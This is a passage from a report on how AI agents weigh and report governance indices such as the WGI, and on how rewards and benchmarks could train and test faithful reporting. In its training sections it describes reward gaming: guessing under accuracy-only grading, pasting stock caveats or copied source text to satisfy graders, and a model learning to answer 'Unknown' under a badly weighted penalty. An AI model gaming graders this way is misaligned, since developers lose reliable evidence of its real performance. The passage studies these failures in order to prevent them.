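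Country A's lead of 0.30 over Country B would move an official with no prior view from even odds to about 3 to 1, the 76 percent chance calculated earlier. That is a weak reason to move a budget, and the decision also depends on what each country needs and how it would spend the money.

Some questions can be answered from the score alone. Suppose an official asks whether Country A passes MCC's corruption indicator, and its adjusted score is 0.05 above the median with a standard error of 0.30. The country passes, because the rule uses the published score. But the chance that its actual level is above the median is only about 57 percent, even if the median has no error. An agent can report the pass as a fact, but it shouldn't present it as proof that Country A is less corrupt than its peers.

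### Agreement between indices

Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a report on AI consciousness, adds that two different newspapers using the same wire report would give him slightly more evidence than two copies of one newspaper.

Governance indices often overlap, like those two papers. The WGI's sources include V-Dem, Freedom House's *Freedom in the World*, the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index and the World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index. Suppose V-Dem supplied the highest of Country A's five readings, 0.80. If an agent then added V-Dem again as a sixth reading, Country A's estimate would rise from 0.40 to 0.46 and its margin of error would shrink from 0.49 to 0.45, although the agent had learned nothing new.

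The World Bank tries to prevent double counting within the WGI. Jiang and colleagues exclude the CPI because it compiles other organizations' data, and they exclude expert assessments that explicitly draw on existing sources. They concede that the remaining experts' judgments may still overlap. An agent that cites the CPI as confirmation of the WGI reintroduces the double counting that these exclusions are meant to prevent.

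The six WGI dimensions also overlap, because many sources contribute to more than one. This is one of the World Bank's reasons for not publishing an overall score. High scores for control of corruption, rule of law and government effectiveness therefore provide less evidence than three separate findings would. Four of the WGI's sources are ratings that development banks use to allocate cheap loans and grants, so a brief that cites a large allocation as further evidence of good governance may be counting one of these ratings twice.

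A formula shows how much such overlap matters. Suppose n indices measure the same thing, each with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent indices would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent indices:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit this result to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.8, three indices count as 3/2.6, or about 1.15, independent ones. Adding more would hardly help, since even a hundred would count as less than 1.25.

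The next table applies the formula to Country A's lead over Country B, assuming that three indices each show a lead of 0.30 with the same standard error.

| Error correlation | Three indices count as | Chance that A is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 81% |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 78% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 76% |

At a correlation of 0.8, an agent that treated the indices as independent would report 89 percent instead of 78.

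The agent can't estimate r, the correlation between the indices' errors, by correlating their published scores, because accurate indices agree even when their errors are unrelated. On the WGI scale, two sources with unrelated errors and error variances of 0.5 would still correlate at 0.67. If the agent has no estimate of r, its safest option is to use one index as the main evidence and mention that the others overlap with it. A second piece of evidence should come from outside the indices, such as an audit.

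### How models treat related evidence

A model may recognize that two sources overlap and still count both. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave models a medical claim, some initial evidence and an additional paper. In three test cases, the additional paper came either from the clinical trial already in the evidence or from a separate trial. GPT-5.5 was right all ten times in each case when asked directly which of two papers came from a separate trial. But when it judged the combined evidence in a new conversation, it marked the additional paper from the same trial as independent support in all 15 runs. It did recognize exact copies as duplicates.

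In two further cases, Krishna and colleagues labelled each paper with its trial and told the model to combine evidence by trial. GPT-5.5's error rate fell from four runs in five to zero, and it still counted separate trials as separate evidence. Two small open-weight models made the error in every run despite the labels. Five cases are too few to estimate how common the error is, but the remedy would be easy to try with governance scores. A tool could return the WGI's list of sources with each score, so that the overlap is in the agent's context when it writes.

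The strongest models can correctly reduce the weight they give to correlated reports when they are told the correlation. Shao and colleagues invented 2,976 cases in which two sources each made three reports about a yes-or-no question. Each report was right 65 percent of the time, and the prompt stated the correlation between reports from the same source. At a correlation of 0.6, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.27 independent reports. (The formula above gives 1.36 because it applies to averages of numbers.) Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them almost exactly that weight. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them a weight of 2.18, and GPT-6 Luna gave them only 0.78 because it stayed close to the starting probability.

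Telling the models to use only the first report from each source made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were in fact independent, because they then ignored good evidence. It helped Haiku only when the reports were closely related. An agent that ignored all but one index could make the same mistake as Opus and Sol, though it would lose less evidence if the indices overlapped heavily.

Repetition can also outweigh the quality of a source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about invented people, places and products. Most models preferred a government agency's version to a newspaper's, and a newspaper's to that of a private individual or social media user. But when the prompt contained a social media user's table twice, all 13 preferred it to the government's version. When two users shared a single table, the models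 still preferred the government's version, so repeating the text mattered more than the number of people behind it.

This could be a problem for revised scores, because an agent may find Country A's old WGI score on several websites and the new one only on the World Bank's. However, the models are from 2024 and early 2025 and had to answer without reasoning first.

Newer models differ widely in what influences them. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote 500 scenarios in which two sources give conflicting reports. They swapped the sources' track records and measured how far this shifted each model's choices. They also varied whether the reports came from independent evidence. The table shows the shifts, in percentage points, for four of the 13 models.

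| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Shift from swapping track records | Shift from changing independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The scenarios leave the dispute open, so no particular shift is correct. But a model that hardly reacts to whether indices are independent would probably give an index that shares sources with another about as much weight as one that doesn't. Asking an agent whether it knows that two indices share sources is therefore a poor test of how it will use them.

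Models may use an answer they would reject if asked to check it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials with 12 models. In logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer still adopted it in 93 to 100 percent of cases when it appeared as outside evidence. In arithmetic, the models gave their own initial answers only 20 to 65 percent of the weight that Bayes' rule requires. An agent might likewise base an argument on a score for Country A that it would call implausible in a separate check.

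### Anchoring on a number

Anchoring is the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates toward it, even if the number is irrelevant. If an agent retrieves a corruption score first, the score could affect how the agent interprets everything it retrieves afterwards.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports the experiment closest to this situation, which tested models that grade other work. An earlier score, shown with details about it, shifted the new ratings of seven of the eight models by 0.09 to 0.71 standard deviations. Part of the shift may have come from presenting the task as a revision of an earlier rating.

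Anchors seem to matter most when a model knows little about the subject. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B with an index on which 0 means the anchor had no effect and 1 means the model repeated it. The median was 0 for general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities. People, by contrast, anchor substantially even when they know something about the answer.

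If the same holds for governance scores, a score would influence an agent's view of a country most when the country is little known. Scores for such countries probably also draw on fewer sources and so have wider margins of error. An agent could still reasonably use the score as the best available estimate, as long as it stayed as uncertain as the margin of error requires.

The order of search results also matters. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) swapped the positions of a document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer on the first page of results. This shifted the answers of nine of ten models by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. The models had more evidence in that condition, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests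 that an agent should gather its main evidence before it forms a view.

The size of these effects depends heavily on the design of the test. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) found mostly positive anchoring effects in six open-source models. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reported 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment with different models, prompts and questions. The results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have picked versions that supported almost any conclusion. None of these experiments on anchoring or related evidence used governance indices, so nobody knows how much agents overweight a WGI score.

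### From a corruption score to a procurement reform

Suppose a draft reads, "Country A scores only 0.40 on control of corruption, so the ministry should pay for an electronic procurement system." The recommendation assumes that much of Country A's corruption occurs in procurement, the government's purchasing of goods and services, and that an electronic system would reduce it. The score supports neither assumption, because it combines perceptions of many kinds of corruption.

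If a score of 0.40 is equally likely whether the main problem is in procurement or in customs, the likelihood ratio is 1. An official who thought there was a one-in-three chance that procurement was the main problem should think the same after reading the score, even if the score had no margin of error. An audit finding that was four times as likely if the main problem was procurement rather than customs would raise the chance to two in three.

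The score is also a poor way to tell whether the reform worked. Suppose only one source covers public contracts, in one of its seven questions about corruption. The reform raises the answer to that question by 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1, a large improvement. The source's average rises by 0.2/7, or 0.029. With the β of 0.2 and the weight of 2/11 from the earlier examples, Country A's estimate would rise by only 0.026. The estimate's margin of error is 0.49, so the WGI could not detect even a very successful reform of this kind.

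The World Bank recommends using the six WGI scores as a first step in broad comparisons, then looking at the individual indicators behind them. Jiang and colleagues also suggest using administrative records, audit findings and data on court cases. In the procurement example, the agent could look for the share of contracts with only one bidder, or compare the prices the government paid with market prices. The WGI score could stay in the brief as background.

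An agent may miss the problem because the score seems to match the question closely. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models pairs of web texts with opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The models sided with a text more often if it began with a line identifying the question as its topic, while adding scientific references had little or even a negative effect. An agent asked about corruption in procurement might similarly favor a page headed "Control of corruption in Country A".

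Those models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, and newer ones seem better at judging relevance. In Krishna and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 consistently ignored positive results that fell outside a claim's scope, such as a cancer trial with the wrong group of patients. But the mismatch was stated in the text the model received. An agent using a governance score may have to open the index's documentation to find out what the score covers.

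### How rankings affect people

The official who reads the brief may not correct these errors, because people make some of them too. Shao and colleagues cite experiments on "correlation neglect", the human tendency to treat related reports as independent. Schuster and colleagues cite research showing that people rate a statement as more accurate after hearing it repeated, sometimes even when its source is doubtful. Three overlapping indices in a brief could therefore persuade an official for the same bad reason they persuaded the agent.

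Governments also respond to being graded. In *Politics by Number* (2015), the political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found that countries were more likely to criminalize human trafficking after the US State Department included them in its annual report on the subject. In later work with Rush Doshi, they argued that the World Bank's Doing Business ranking had influenced business regulation around the world.

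This research shows that ratings have influence, but not that officials overweight them. A government may doubt a ranking and still have good reason to improve its position if investors or donors use it. In an anchoring experiment, the number is irrelevant and has no such consequences, so shifting an estimate toward it is clearly an error. An agent should distinguish "Donors will react to Country A's lower rank" from "Country A has become more corrupt," because a brief can easily confuse the two claims, and the first may be true even if the second is not.

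### The case for relying on an index

An agent can also give an index too little weight. An official who knows nothing about Country A can only assume that it is somewhere in the worldwide distribution, which has a standard deviation of 1. A score based on five sources has a standard error of 0.30, so if the statistical model's assumptions hold, it removes about 91 percent of the initial variance. An agent that left the score out because of its margin of error would discard a lot of information.

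The likely substitutes for an index are often worse. If the agent relies on news stories, a country with a free press may look more corrupt than one that jails journalists, because its newspapers report more scandals. The official also can't tell which stories the agent found but left out. If the agent relies on its own impression, the result depends on the model, since GPT-4o and Llama showed opposite slants. An index at least applies the same method to every country, and anyone can check the WGI's calculations.

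Jiang and colleagues add that corruption often leaves no paper trail, so records of audits and prosecutions are incomplete. They also argue that outside surveys and expert ratings are harder for a government to manipulate than an indicator based on its formal rules. In *Worldwide Governance Indicators Project*, Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2007) defended an older version of their own index against 11 criticisms, rejecting them all as conceptually wrong or empirically unsupported.

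The index is strongest as evidence for broad comparisons between countries whose scores are far apart. It is much weaker evidence about the procurement system, where a thorough audit of Country A's contracts is better even though it covers only one country. Auditors can also choose contracts at random, while a handful of news stories covers only what journalists happened to publish.

A paragraph that answered the ministry's original question about budget support and gave the WGI its proper weight might read: "Country A is probably ahead of Country B on control of corruption (about a 76 percent chance, WGI 2025 edition). The CPI also puts Country A ahead, but it shares some sources with the WGI. The gap is too small to justify moving the money, and recent audits of the two treasuries would better show how each would spend it."

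## Training models to report indices faithfully

An agent can give a WGI score its proper weight if it is told exactly how, but most officials won't give it those instructions. Developers who want the agent to do this by default have to train it. Most of the studies below use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The model learns to do whatever scores well, even if the developers didn't intend it.

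### Why grading for correct answers favors guessing

Suppose a training question asks for Country A's control of corruption score in 2010, and the model has a 30 percent chance of recalling it correctly. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

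Models are especially prone to inventing governance scores. Kalai and colleagues show that when a model trained only to predict text produces arbitrary facts such as birthdays, its error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear just once in its training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The exact digits of a WGI score are almost as arbitrary as a birthday, and most scores appear on few pages.

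Web search makes a correct answer more likely, but if the search finds nothing, the model still gets more reward for guessing than for admitting it doesn't know.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors and telling the model how large the penalty is. If the model should answer only when it is more than t sure, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points, which is three points for a threshold of 75 percent. The guess about Country A would then have an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, and the model would do better to abstain.

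*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of this work published in *Nature* in 2026, shows how ordinary grading can make a more careful model look worse. It tested four models on 4,326 factual questions, using a safeguard that had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced Gemini 3 Pro's errors from about 28 to 9 percent of the questions, but it also reduced correct answers from 71 to 61 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt explained how abstentions would count, and each error subtracted the equivalent of one point, the safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models followed the same pattern.

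### Rewards for honest confidence

A grader can also score how sure the model says it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, then subtracted a penalty for miscalibration:

reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's guess about Country A has a 0.3 probability of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.3, it scores 0.51 when right and –0.09 when wrong, for an average of 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09. If it states 0.9, it scores 0.99 when right and –0.81 when wrong, for an average of –0.27.

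| Grading rule | Guess, confidence 0.3 | Guess, confidence 0.9 | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Correct answers minus the squared gap | 0.09 | –0.27 | 0 |
| Three-point penalty for errors | –1.80 | –1.80 | 0 |

(In the middle row, "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer with a confidence of zero.)

In general, a model with a chance p of being right that states a confidence q receives an average reward of p² − (q − p)². The squared gap is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right. The reward also rises with p, so the model can't gain by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. But a guess with an honest confidence still earns more than no answer. This reward teaches a model to label its guesses, and the developer has to decide what the agent should do with them.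 When an agent writing a policy brief gives a score a 30 percent chance of being right, it should look the score up in the database.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

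| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Squared-gap reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The squared-gap reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task with little loss of accuracy. On six other sets of questions, the error was still 0.21, about the gap between a stated confidence of 80 percent and an accuracy of 60 percent. Training on correct answers alone left the model worse calibrated on those questions than no training.

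Prompting improved calibration much less than the reward did. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained only to answer correctly to analyze its uncertainty first, its calibration error on the training task fell just from 0.37 to 0.34.

Newer methods have narrowed the gap on unfamiliar tasks but not closed it. In *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), the model rates its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It loses points for any difference between the two ratings when the answer is correct, and for confidence in its reasoning when the answer is wrong. Lee and Lee trained Qwen3-8B on math problems and tested it on other subjects, where its calibration error was 0.17, compared with 0.22 for the reward from Damani and colleagues and 0.48 for training on correct answers only.

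Denney and DiGiuseppe included V-Dem's ratings in their tests of JEV, a commercial model. JEV's maker says it trains the model for calibrated probabilities but hasn't published the reward. Denney and DiGiuseppe found that JEV was better calibrated than GPT-6 Luna on all eight tasks where they compared the two, but not consistently better than Qwen3.8-27B. They point out that calibration depends on the data as well as the model. A developer who wants calibrated answers about governance scores should therefore probably include such scores in the training.

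### Certain of the copy, uncertain of the score

A perfectly calibrated agent could still omit the margin of error every time, because calibration training concerns the chance that the model's answer is right, while the margin describes how far the World Bank's estimate may be from Country A's actual level of governance. An agent that copies 0.40 from the current dataset can be 99 percent sure that it copied the number correctly, even though the 90 percent range is –0.09 to 0.89. A grader that compares the answer with the dataset would give "0.40, confidence 0.99" nearly full marks.

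Readers can also confuse an agent's confidence in a figure with the uncertainty published for the index. "Country A scored 0.40 (90 percent confidence)" could mean that the agent is fairly sure of the figure, or it could be a garbled reference to the World Bank's 90 percent range. An agent should express doubt about its own work in different terms, such as "I could not confirm this figure".

Sometimes the index's uncertainty and the agent's own uncertainty affect the same claim. Country A has a 76 percent chance of being ahead of Country B if the agent has the right scores. Suppose that chance is 50 percent if the scores are wrong, and that the agent is 90 percent likely to have the right ones. The overall chance that Country A is ahead is then 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 73 percent. If the agent recalled the scores and is only 30 percent likely to be right, the overall chance drops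 to about 58 percent. Looking up the scores removes most of the agent's uncertainty but doesn't reduce the index's.

Developers can't apply the squared-gap reward to the index's uncertainty, because the reward depends on a known outcome and nobody observes Country A's actual level of governance. A grader could instead calculate the 76 percent from the published standard errors and penalize the agent for stating a different figure. This would teach the agent to repeat the publisher's uncertainty estimates, including any mistakes in them. If the published margins are too narrow, the agent would learn to be overconfident by the same amount.

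### Rewards for supported citations

A calibration reward doesn't check where a figure came from. To check that, a grader has to open the cited pages. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, did this for search agents that answer questions containing several clues. They broke each question into short factual statements and gave the agent credit for a statement only if its final response named the people or things involved, its cited pages supported the statement, and the statement connected to the answer through other supported statements. The share of statements that passed made up 30 percent of the reward, and the rest depended on whether the answer was correct.

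The table shows averages for their larger agent on questions with about ten statements each.

| Training | Pages cited | Statements supported by cited pages | Supported and connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Then correct answers only | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Then correct answers and citations | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Rewarding only correct answers made the agent's evidence worse than before reinforcement learning. Adding a citation reward reversed this, although the evidence was only modestly better than after training on worked examples. The citation reward also improved accuracy on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. With a long context, the agent scored 24.8 percent, compared with 18.9 percent when it was rewarded only for correct answers.

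Without the connection check, the agents earned reward by finding people or things that matched a single statement but had nothing to do with the answer, and the smaller agent's accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5 to 15.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues counted at most 20 links per response, so that an agent couldn't earn reward by citing everything it had seen. In a manual check, the language model that judged support assessed 95 percent of 164 statements correctly. But those statements came from an agent that hadn't yet been trained with reinforcement learning, so the check doesn't show how accurate the judge is once an agent has learned to exploit its mistakes.

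*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instructs its judge to count a claim as fully supported if most of its information matches the source. That judge might accept "Country A is clearly ahead of Country B, with 0.40 against 0.10", since only "clearly" is missing from the page. Even a strict judge would accept "Country A scored 0.40" without its margin of error, because the omission doesn't make the score unsupported. Either judge would also accept a figure that matches an outdated page. Citation rewards therefore reduce the number of unsourced figures but do little about old editions and missing caveats.

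### Rubrics for long reports

A grader needs a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, to reward what a report includes. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter agent. For each question, a separate model first searched the web and wrote criteria based on what it found. During training, this model compared the agent's attempts and added criteria for new strengths and new bad habits. The agent's average score on four benchmarks for long reports was 53.9 after training on worked examples and rose to 65.6 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's much more expensive research agent scored 64.9.

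The criteria had to fit the question. In a shorter experiment, Shao and colleagues used one general rubric for every question, and the average score barely moved, from 54.7 to 54.8. Scores rose on questions about scientific literature and fell on the other three benchmarks. Criteria written after a search raised the average to 56.7. For a governance brief, a general criterion might be "expresses appropriate uncertainty." A grader who had looked up the scores could write a more specific one, such as "Says that Country B may be ahead, because the gap of 0.30 is within the margin of error."

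Rubrics can cover failures that citation checks miss, including omitted margins of error and scores used as evidence for something they don't measure. But they contain only the criteria their writer thought of. If a model writes the rubric without information about the World Bank's 2025 recalculation of the WGI, the rubric won't include a criterion for stating the edition.

Reinforcement learning of this kind also has trouble teaching rare behavior. It compares several attempts at the same question, so the agent learns from a criterion only if some attempts meet it and others don't. Shao and colleagues remove criteria added during training when every attempt gets the same score on them. If the agent never reports a margin of error, every attempt would score zero on a new criterion that asks for one, and the criterion would be removed. The agent would first have to see worked examples with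 margins. It may not need many, since starting with just 5 percent of the roughly 16,000 worked examples gave better results than starting with none.

Developers also have to decide how to weight the parts of a reward. *Dr.Credit* (2026) bases 70 percent of the reward for a research report on the rubric and 15 percent on citations. Going from no valid citations to perfect ones therefore raises the reward about as much as gaining 21 points out of 100 on the rubric. Another 5 percent rises with the length of the report up to a cap, which is the wrong incentive for a two-page brief.

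### Training an agent to look scores up

Rewarding an agent only for correct answers still encourages it to use a database if its recall is unreliable. If the agent has a 30 percent chance of recalling Country A's score correctly and a 95 percent chance of fetching it correctly, its average reward is about three times as high when it fetches the score. But if the training questions are about famous facts that the model already knows, a search adds time without increasing the reward. An agent trained on such questions could learn to rely on its memory, even for scores that a publisher later revises.

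The reward affected how much Zhang and colleagues' agents searched. Under both rewards, the number of tool calls fell at first as the agents learned to avoid running out of space. When only correct answers were rewarded, the number then rose slightly before falling again. These agents had learned to guess from the last few clues without checking the others. When citations were also rewarded, the number kept rising after the initial fall. This makes sense because an agent that recalls a figure from memory still has to find a page to cite to earn the extra points.

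An agent can also learn which tool suits a question. Shao and colleagues trained an agent that used its paper-search tool 90 percent of the time on scientific questions, and web search and browsing about 55 percent of the time on general questions. Ideally, an agent writing governance briefs would learn to query the World Bank's database for a WGI score and search the web for news about a reform.

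Rewarding a model for the number of calls it makes is a cruder approach. *Dr.Credit* bases 5 percent of its reward on this number, up to a cap, and gives separate credit based on the evidence that searches find. A reward based only on the count would give a pointless search as much credit as a query for Country A's score.

None of these rewards directly favors looking a figure up over recalling it. Trainers could have the training database return invented scores, which the model can't have memorized, so that only an agent that reads the tool's output can answer correctly. They could also check the log and give no credit for a score that never appeared in it. Both are suggestions, and neither would stop an agent from requesting the wrong series. To address that error, the training questions would need to include plausible wrong series, such as the standard error stored next to the estimate.

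### When caution earns too much

Suppose an agent answers two types of question equally often and is right 90 percent of the time on the first and 30 percent on the second. If it always states a confidence of 0.6, its calibration error is zero because its confidence matches its average accuracy. But the official can't tell from that confidence which answers are more likely to be right. The squared-gap reward discourages this, since always stating 0.6 earns 0.36 points on average, while stating 0.9 on the first type and 0.3 on the second earns 0.45.

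The incentive doesn't always work well. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues with a calibration error of only 0.03, the model's confidence roughly matched how often it was right, but was a much weaker guide to which answers were right. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Prose has no equivalent of the squared gap to protect against blanket hedging. If a rubric gives a point for mentioning uncertainty, an agent can earn it in every brief by writing "governance scores should be interpreted with caution." Shao and colleagues found responses that copied source text word for word to ensure that the citations supported them, and countered this with criteria that deduct points. An agent trained to include caveats could likewise paste the World Bank's general warning under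 every score, and a citation check would accept it.

A badly weighted reward can also teach a model to give up. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried doubling the squared-gap penalty. A guess with a 30 percent chance of being right, reported with 30 percent confidence, then earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21, or −0.12, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The model therefore earns more by giving up whenever its chance of being right is below 50 percent.

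They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, with this reward on the same kind of question that Damani and colleagues used. With the doubled penalty, the model answered 9.6 percent of the hardest questions correctly, compared with 20.3 percent with the normal penalty and 21.0 percent after training on correct answers only. On a set of difficult math problems, the model trained with the doubled penalty got almost no answers right. By the end of training, it sometimes just replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

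For governance scores, the hard questions are probably about countries that few sources cover, where an official most needs help. "Unknown" is a good answer only if the agent then queries the database. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that make a model slightly overconfident or underconfident without giving it an incentive to give up. The models mostly leaned as intended, so a developer of policy tools could train a model to be slightly underconfident without having to accept refusals.

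An agent might also refuse to use an index because every score has a margin of error. Grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" could encourage this. "Country A is probably ahead (about a 76 percent chance)" fits none of those labels, and if the grader counts it as an abstention, it scores no higher than a refusal. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own scheme, calling it a "false trichotomy".

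### Examples that would reward the relevant caveat

Training examples could come in similar pairs, where a caveat matters in one case but not in the other, to teach models neither to omit necessary caveats nor to add unnecessary ones. The examples below are proposals that none of the studies above tested. Each score in them has a standard error of 0.30.

| Situation | Sentence to reward | Sentence to penalize |
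|---|---|---|
| A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.10 | A is probably ahead of B (about a 76 percent chance). | A is ahead of B. |
| A scores 1.40 and B scores –0.60 | A is ahead of B. | A may be ahead of B, but governance scores are uncertain. |
| A is 0.05 above the median on MCC's indicator, and the official asks whether it passes | A passes. | A's score is too uncertain to say. |
| A's 2023 score is 0.25 in the old edition and 0.35 in the new one, which gives 0.33 for 2024 | A's score was almost the same in both years. | A's score rose from 0.25 to 0.33. |

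The mix of training examples matters as much as their wording. If 90 percent of the cases needed a caveat, an agent that always added one would be right 90 percent of the time, and training would do little to teach it when a caveat is needed. With an even split, always adding a caveat or never adding one would be right only half the time, and an agent could do better only by using the gap between scores and the standard errors.

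The grader should give credit for a caveat only if the scores are correct. A sentence about the margin of error shouldn't make up for a score from the wrong country. Zhang and colleagues found that a similar rule mattered for citations. When they gave citation credit to wrong answers too, the smaller agent's accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5 to 13.3 percent.

A program like the extended verifier proposed for Proof-Carrying Numbers could check the scores, the editions and the "76 percent" figure. A language model would have to judge whether "A may be ahead" is a useful warning or padding. Developers should have people check a sample of the model's decisions throughout training, because the agent will keep finding new phrases that the model rates highly.

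## Testing whether an agent reports indices faithfully

Developers who train an agent this way, and ministries that want to use it, still need to check whether the training worked. The existing benchmarks below, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, can test some of this, but they were not designed for governance indices.

### What current benchmarks measure

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) combines four tests into one score. They cover recall, answering with a search tool, answering from a supplied document, and questions about images. An agent that writes policy briefs depends much more on search and supplied documents than on recall, so its results on those two tests are more useful than the combined score.

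*NaijaFacts* (2026) is closer in subject because it tests recall of facts about Nigeria, and most of the correct answers are numbers from official statistics. Each question comes in five languages with the same correct answer, so any difference in accuracy must be due to the language. The same design could show whether an agent reports Country A's score less accurately when the official writes in French.

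In *Exploring the Meta-level Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026), models use tools to fetch World Bank indicators and answer questions such as whether one country had a higher value than another in 2020. An aid ministry would ask almost the same question. But if a test used this format for WGI scores, a plain "yes" would count as correct when asked whether Country A scored higher than Country B, even though A's lead is 0.30 and there is a one-in-four chance that B is ahead.

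Tests of longer reports check numbers in prose. *DataSTORM* (2026) describes an agent that writes reports from large databases. One of its developers compared 50 numerical claims with the query results they cited. Of these, 86 percent matched, 10 percent didn't and 4 percent were unclear. None of the queries had fetched substantively wrong data, so the known errors arose after the data was retrieved. A display check like Proof-Carrying Numbers could catch them.

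*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that readers can't verify 10 to 20 percent of the claims in AI-written investment reports from the cited sources. One report dated the end of an investigation into Amazon to February 2024, but the page it cited gives November 3. *CompareDR* (2026) uses a stricter citation check than most, in which the grader has to compare dates, scales, denominators and qualifications, and can mark a claim as only partly supported. But "Country A scored 0.40 in 2024" would probably pass even though it omits the score's margin of error, because the cited page supports everything the claim does include.

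*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what a governance test needs. It gave three agents 540 questions about US company filings and checked each number in their answers in three ways. The value check compares the digits with the source. The binding check covers what the number refers to, including the company, the period and the unit. The support check covers whether the digits and what they refer to are both backed by an authoritative filing that has not been superseded.

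One question was how many Take-Two Interactive shares the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. A filing does list that number, but only for one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. In errors of this kind, the value is in the source but the claim misstates what it refers to (its binding). They made up 67.5 to 81.8 percent of each agent's failing claims. On questions about group totals, about 91 percent of claims passed the value check, but fewer than half passed the binding check.

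The group questions are deliberately hard, and the agents could only use a fixed keyword search. In a separate trial with standardized queries, a search of that size found all the necessary evidence for 57 percent of questions. An agent that can keep searching might therefore make fewer errors. The pattern of errors is more likely than their number to carry over to governance indices, because some of the traps are similar. For example, these filings gave values in thousands of dollars before January 3, 2023, and have given them in dollars since then. Similarly, an agent could confuse the WGI's old percentile ranks with its new scores, because both run from 0 to 100.

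None of these benchmarks appears to score whether an agent reports the margin of error to the reader. Figures in company filings don't come with one, and neither do most of the facts in tests of recall.

### Eight checks for each figure

A test for governance indices could combine the best parts of these benchmarks. The proposed version below, which nobody has run, scores every index figure in a brief on eight checks.

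| Check | A figure passes if |
|---|---|
| Value | Its digits and sign match a number in the source, after reasonable rounding |
| Unit | The brief names the right indicator and scale |
| Country | The number belongs to the country named |
| Year | The number describes the year named |
| Edition | The number comes from the edition the request calls for, and the brief names that edition |
| Margin of error | The brief gives the correct range, or a correct probability based on it |
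| Citation support | The linked page contains the whole claim |
| Comparison | The scores share an edition and a dimension, and the wording fits the margin |

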